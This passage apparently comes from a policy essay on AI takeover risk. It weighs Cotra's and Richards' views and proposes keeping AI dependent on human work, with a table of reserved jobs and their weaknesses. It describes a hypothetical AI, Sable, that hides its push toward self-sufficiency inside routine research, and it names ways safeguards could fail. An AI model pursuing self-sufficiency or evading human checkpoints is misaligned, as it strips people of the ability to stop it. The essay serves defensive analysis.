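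However, it would have to know what to measure. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators from the 1930s, but chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. The case supports Landry and Ellen's view that people easily miss harmful effects, but also their critics' view that people can correct them afterwards.

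The claim that control must eventually fail is also weaker than it sounds, because "eventually" could mean in a million years. Few researchers have taken up the full argument. A milder version is much easier to accept, and Richards and colleagues give an example from the Late Devonian, over 350 million years ago. Spreading plants are thought to have changed the atmosphere and so helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. It also shows that organisms can destroy others without competing with them, hunting them or noticing them.

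### Keeping watch on a shrinking dependence

If AI's need for people is real but shrinking, governments should want to know how fast it is shrinking, and the map of the AI production stack that Cotra wants would help them find out. Richards and colleagues would rather focus on present harms such as surveillance and manipulation, and they are right that governments can't attend to everything. But their own argument is a reason to fund such a map, because people can't use a checkpoint if they don't know where it is. The map would also help with ordinary problems, such as finding out which supplier's loss could stop a country's chip factories.

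Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is trying to make itself more self-sufficient. These could be hard to recognise, since the AI in the story of Sable promotes robotics research and laboratory automation, which companies routinely do for their own reasons. Cotra also warns against waiting until AI is plainly self-sufficient before adopting safety measures, because a takeover might come first.

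A bolder policy would deliberately keep some of the dependence by requiring that people continue to do certain work AI cannot run without. The choice of work matters because withdrawing some kinds would stop an AI quickly, while withdrawing others would take years to stop it.

| Work reserved for people | If they stopped | Weakness as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Running the electricity grid | Most AI stops within days | Homes and hospitals lose power too |
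| Refuelling and repairing data centres | Each site stops at its next serious fault or power cut | Robots may soon be able to do it |
| Servicing chip-printing machines | The supply of new chips ends quickly, but existing chips run for years | Too slow in an emergency |
| Approving high-risk decisions | The decision waits | Fails if the AI can go ahead without approval |

Any such rule would cost money, and the shipping example shows why a company or country would hesitate to adopt it alone. The rule would be easiest to enforce where supply is most concentrated. Since ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, a condition in its service contracts could bind every factory that uses them. But a small group of indispensable people would also be an obvious target for bribes and threats. Cotra's point about numbers therefore favours spreading the work over many people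 in several countries, even at a higher cost.

The people would also have to stay good at their jobs. An engineer who watches a machine do the repairs for ten years may no longer be able to do them. Regular drills, in which staff ran a site for a week without AI, would maintain their skills and show whether the requirement still had any practical effect.

Such drills would also test how much people depend on AI. *The AI apocalypse myth* notes that AIs depend on humans to exist, but not the reverse. That imbalance gives people much of their bargaining power, and it will fade if farms, hospitals and power grids come to rely on AI. People can credibly threaten to stop working for AI only if they could cope without it, so a country that wanted to preserve that threat would need to be able to feed its population and supply electricity with the AI switched off.
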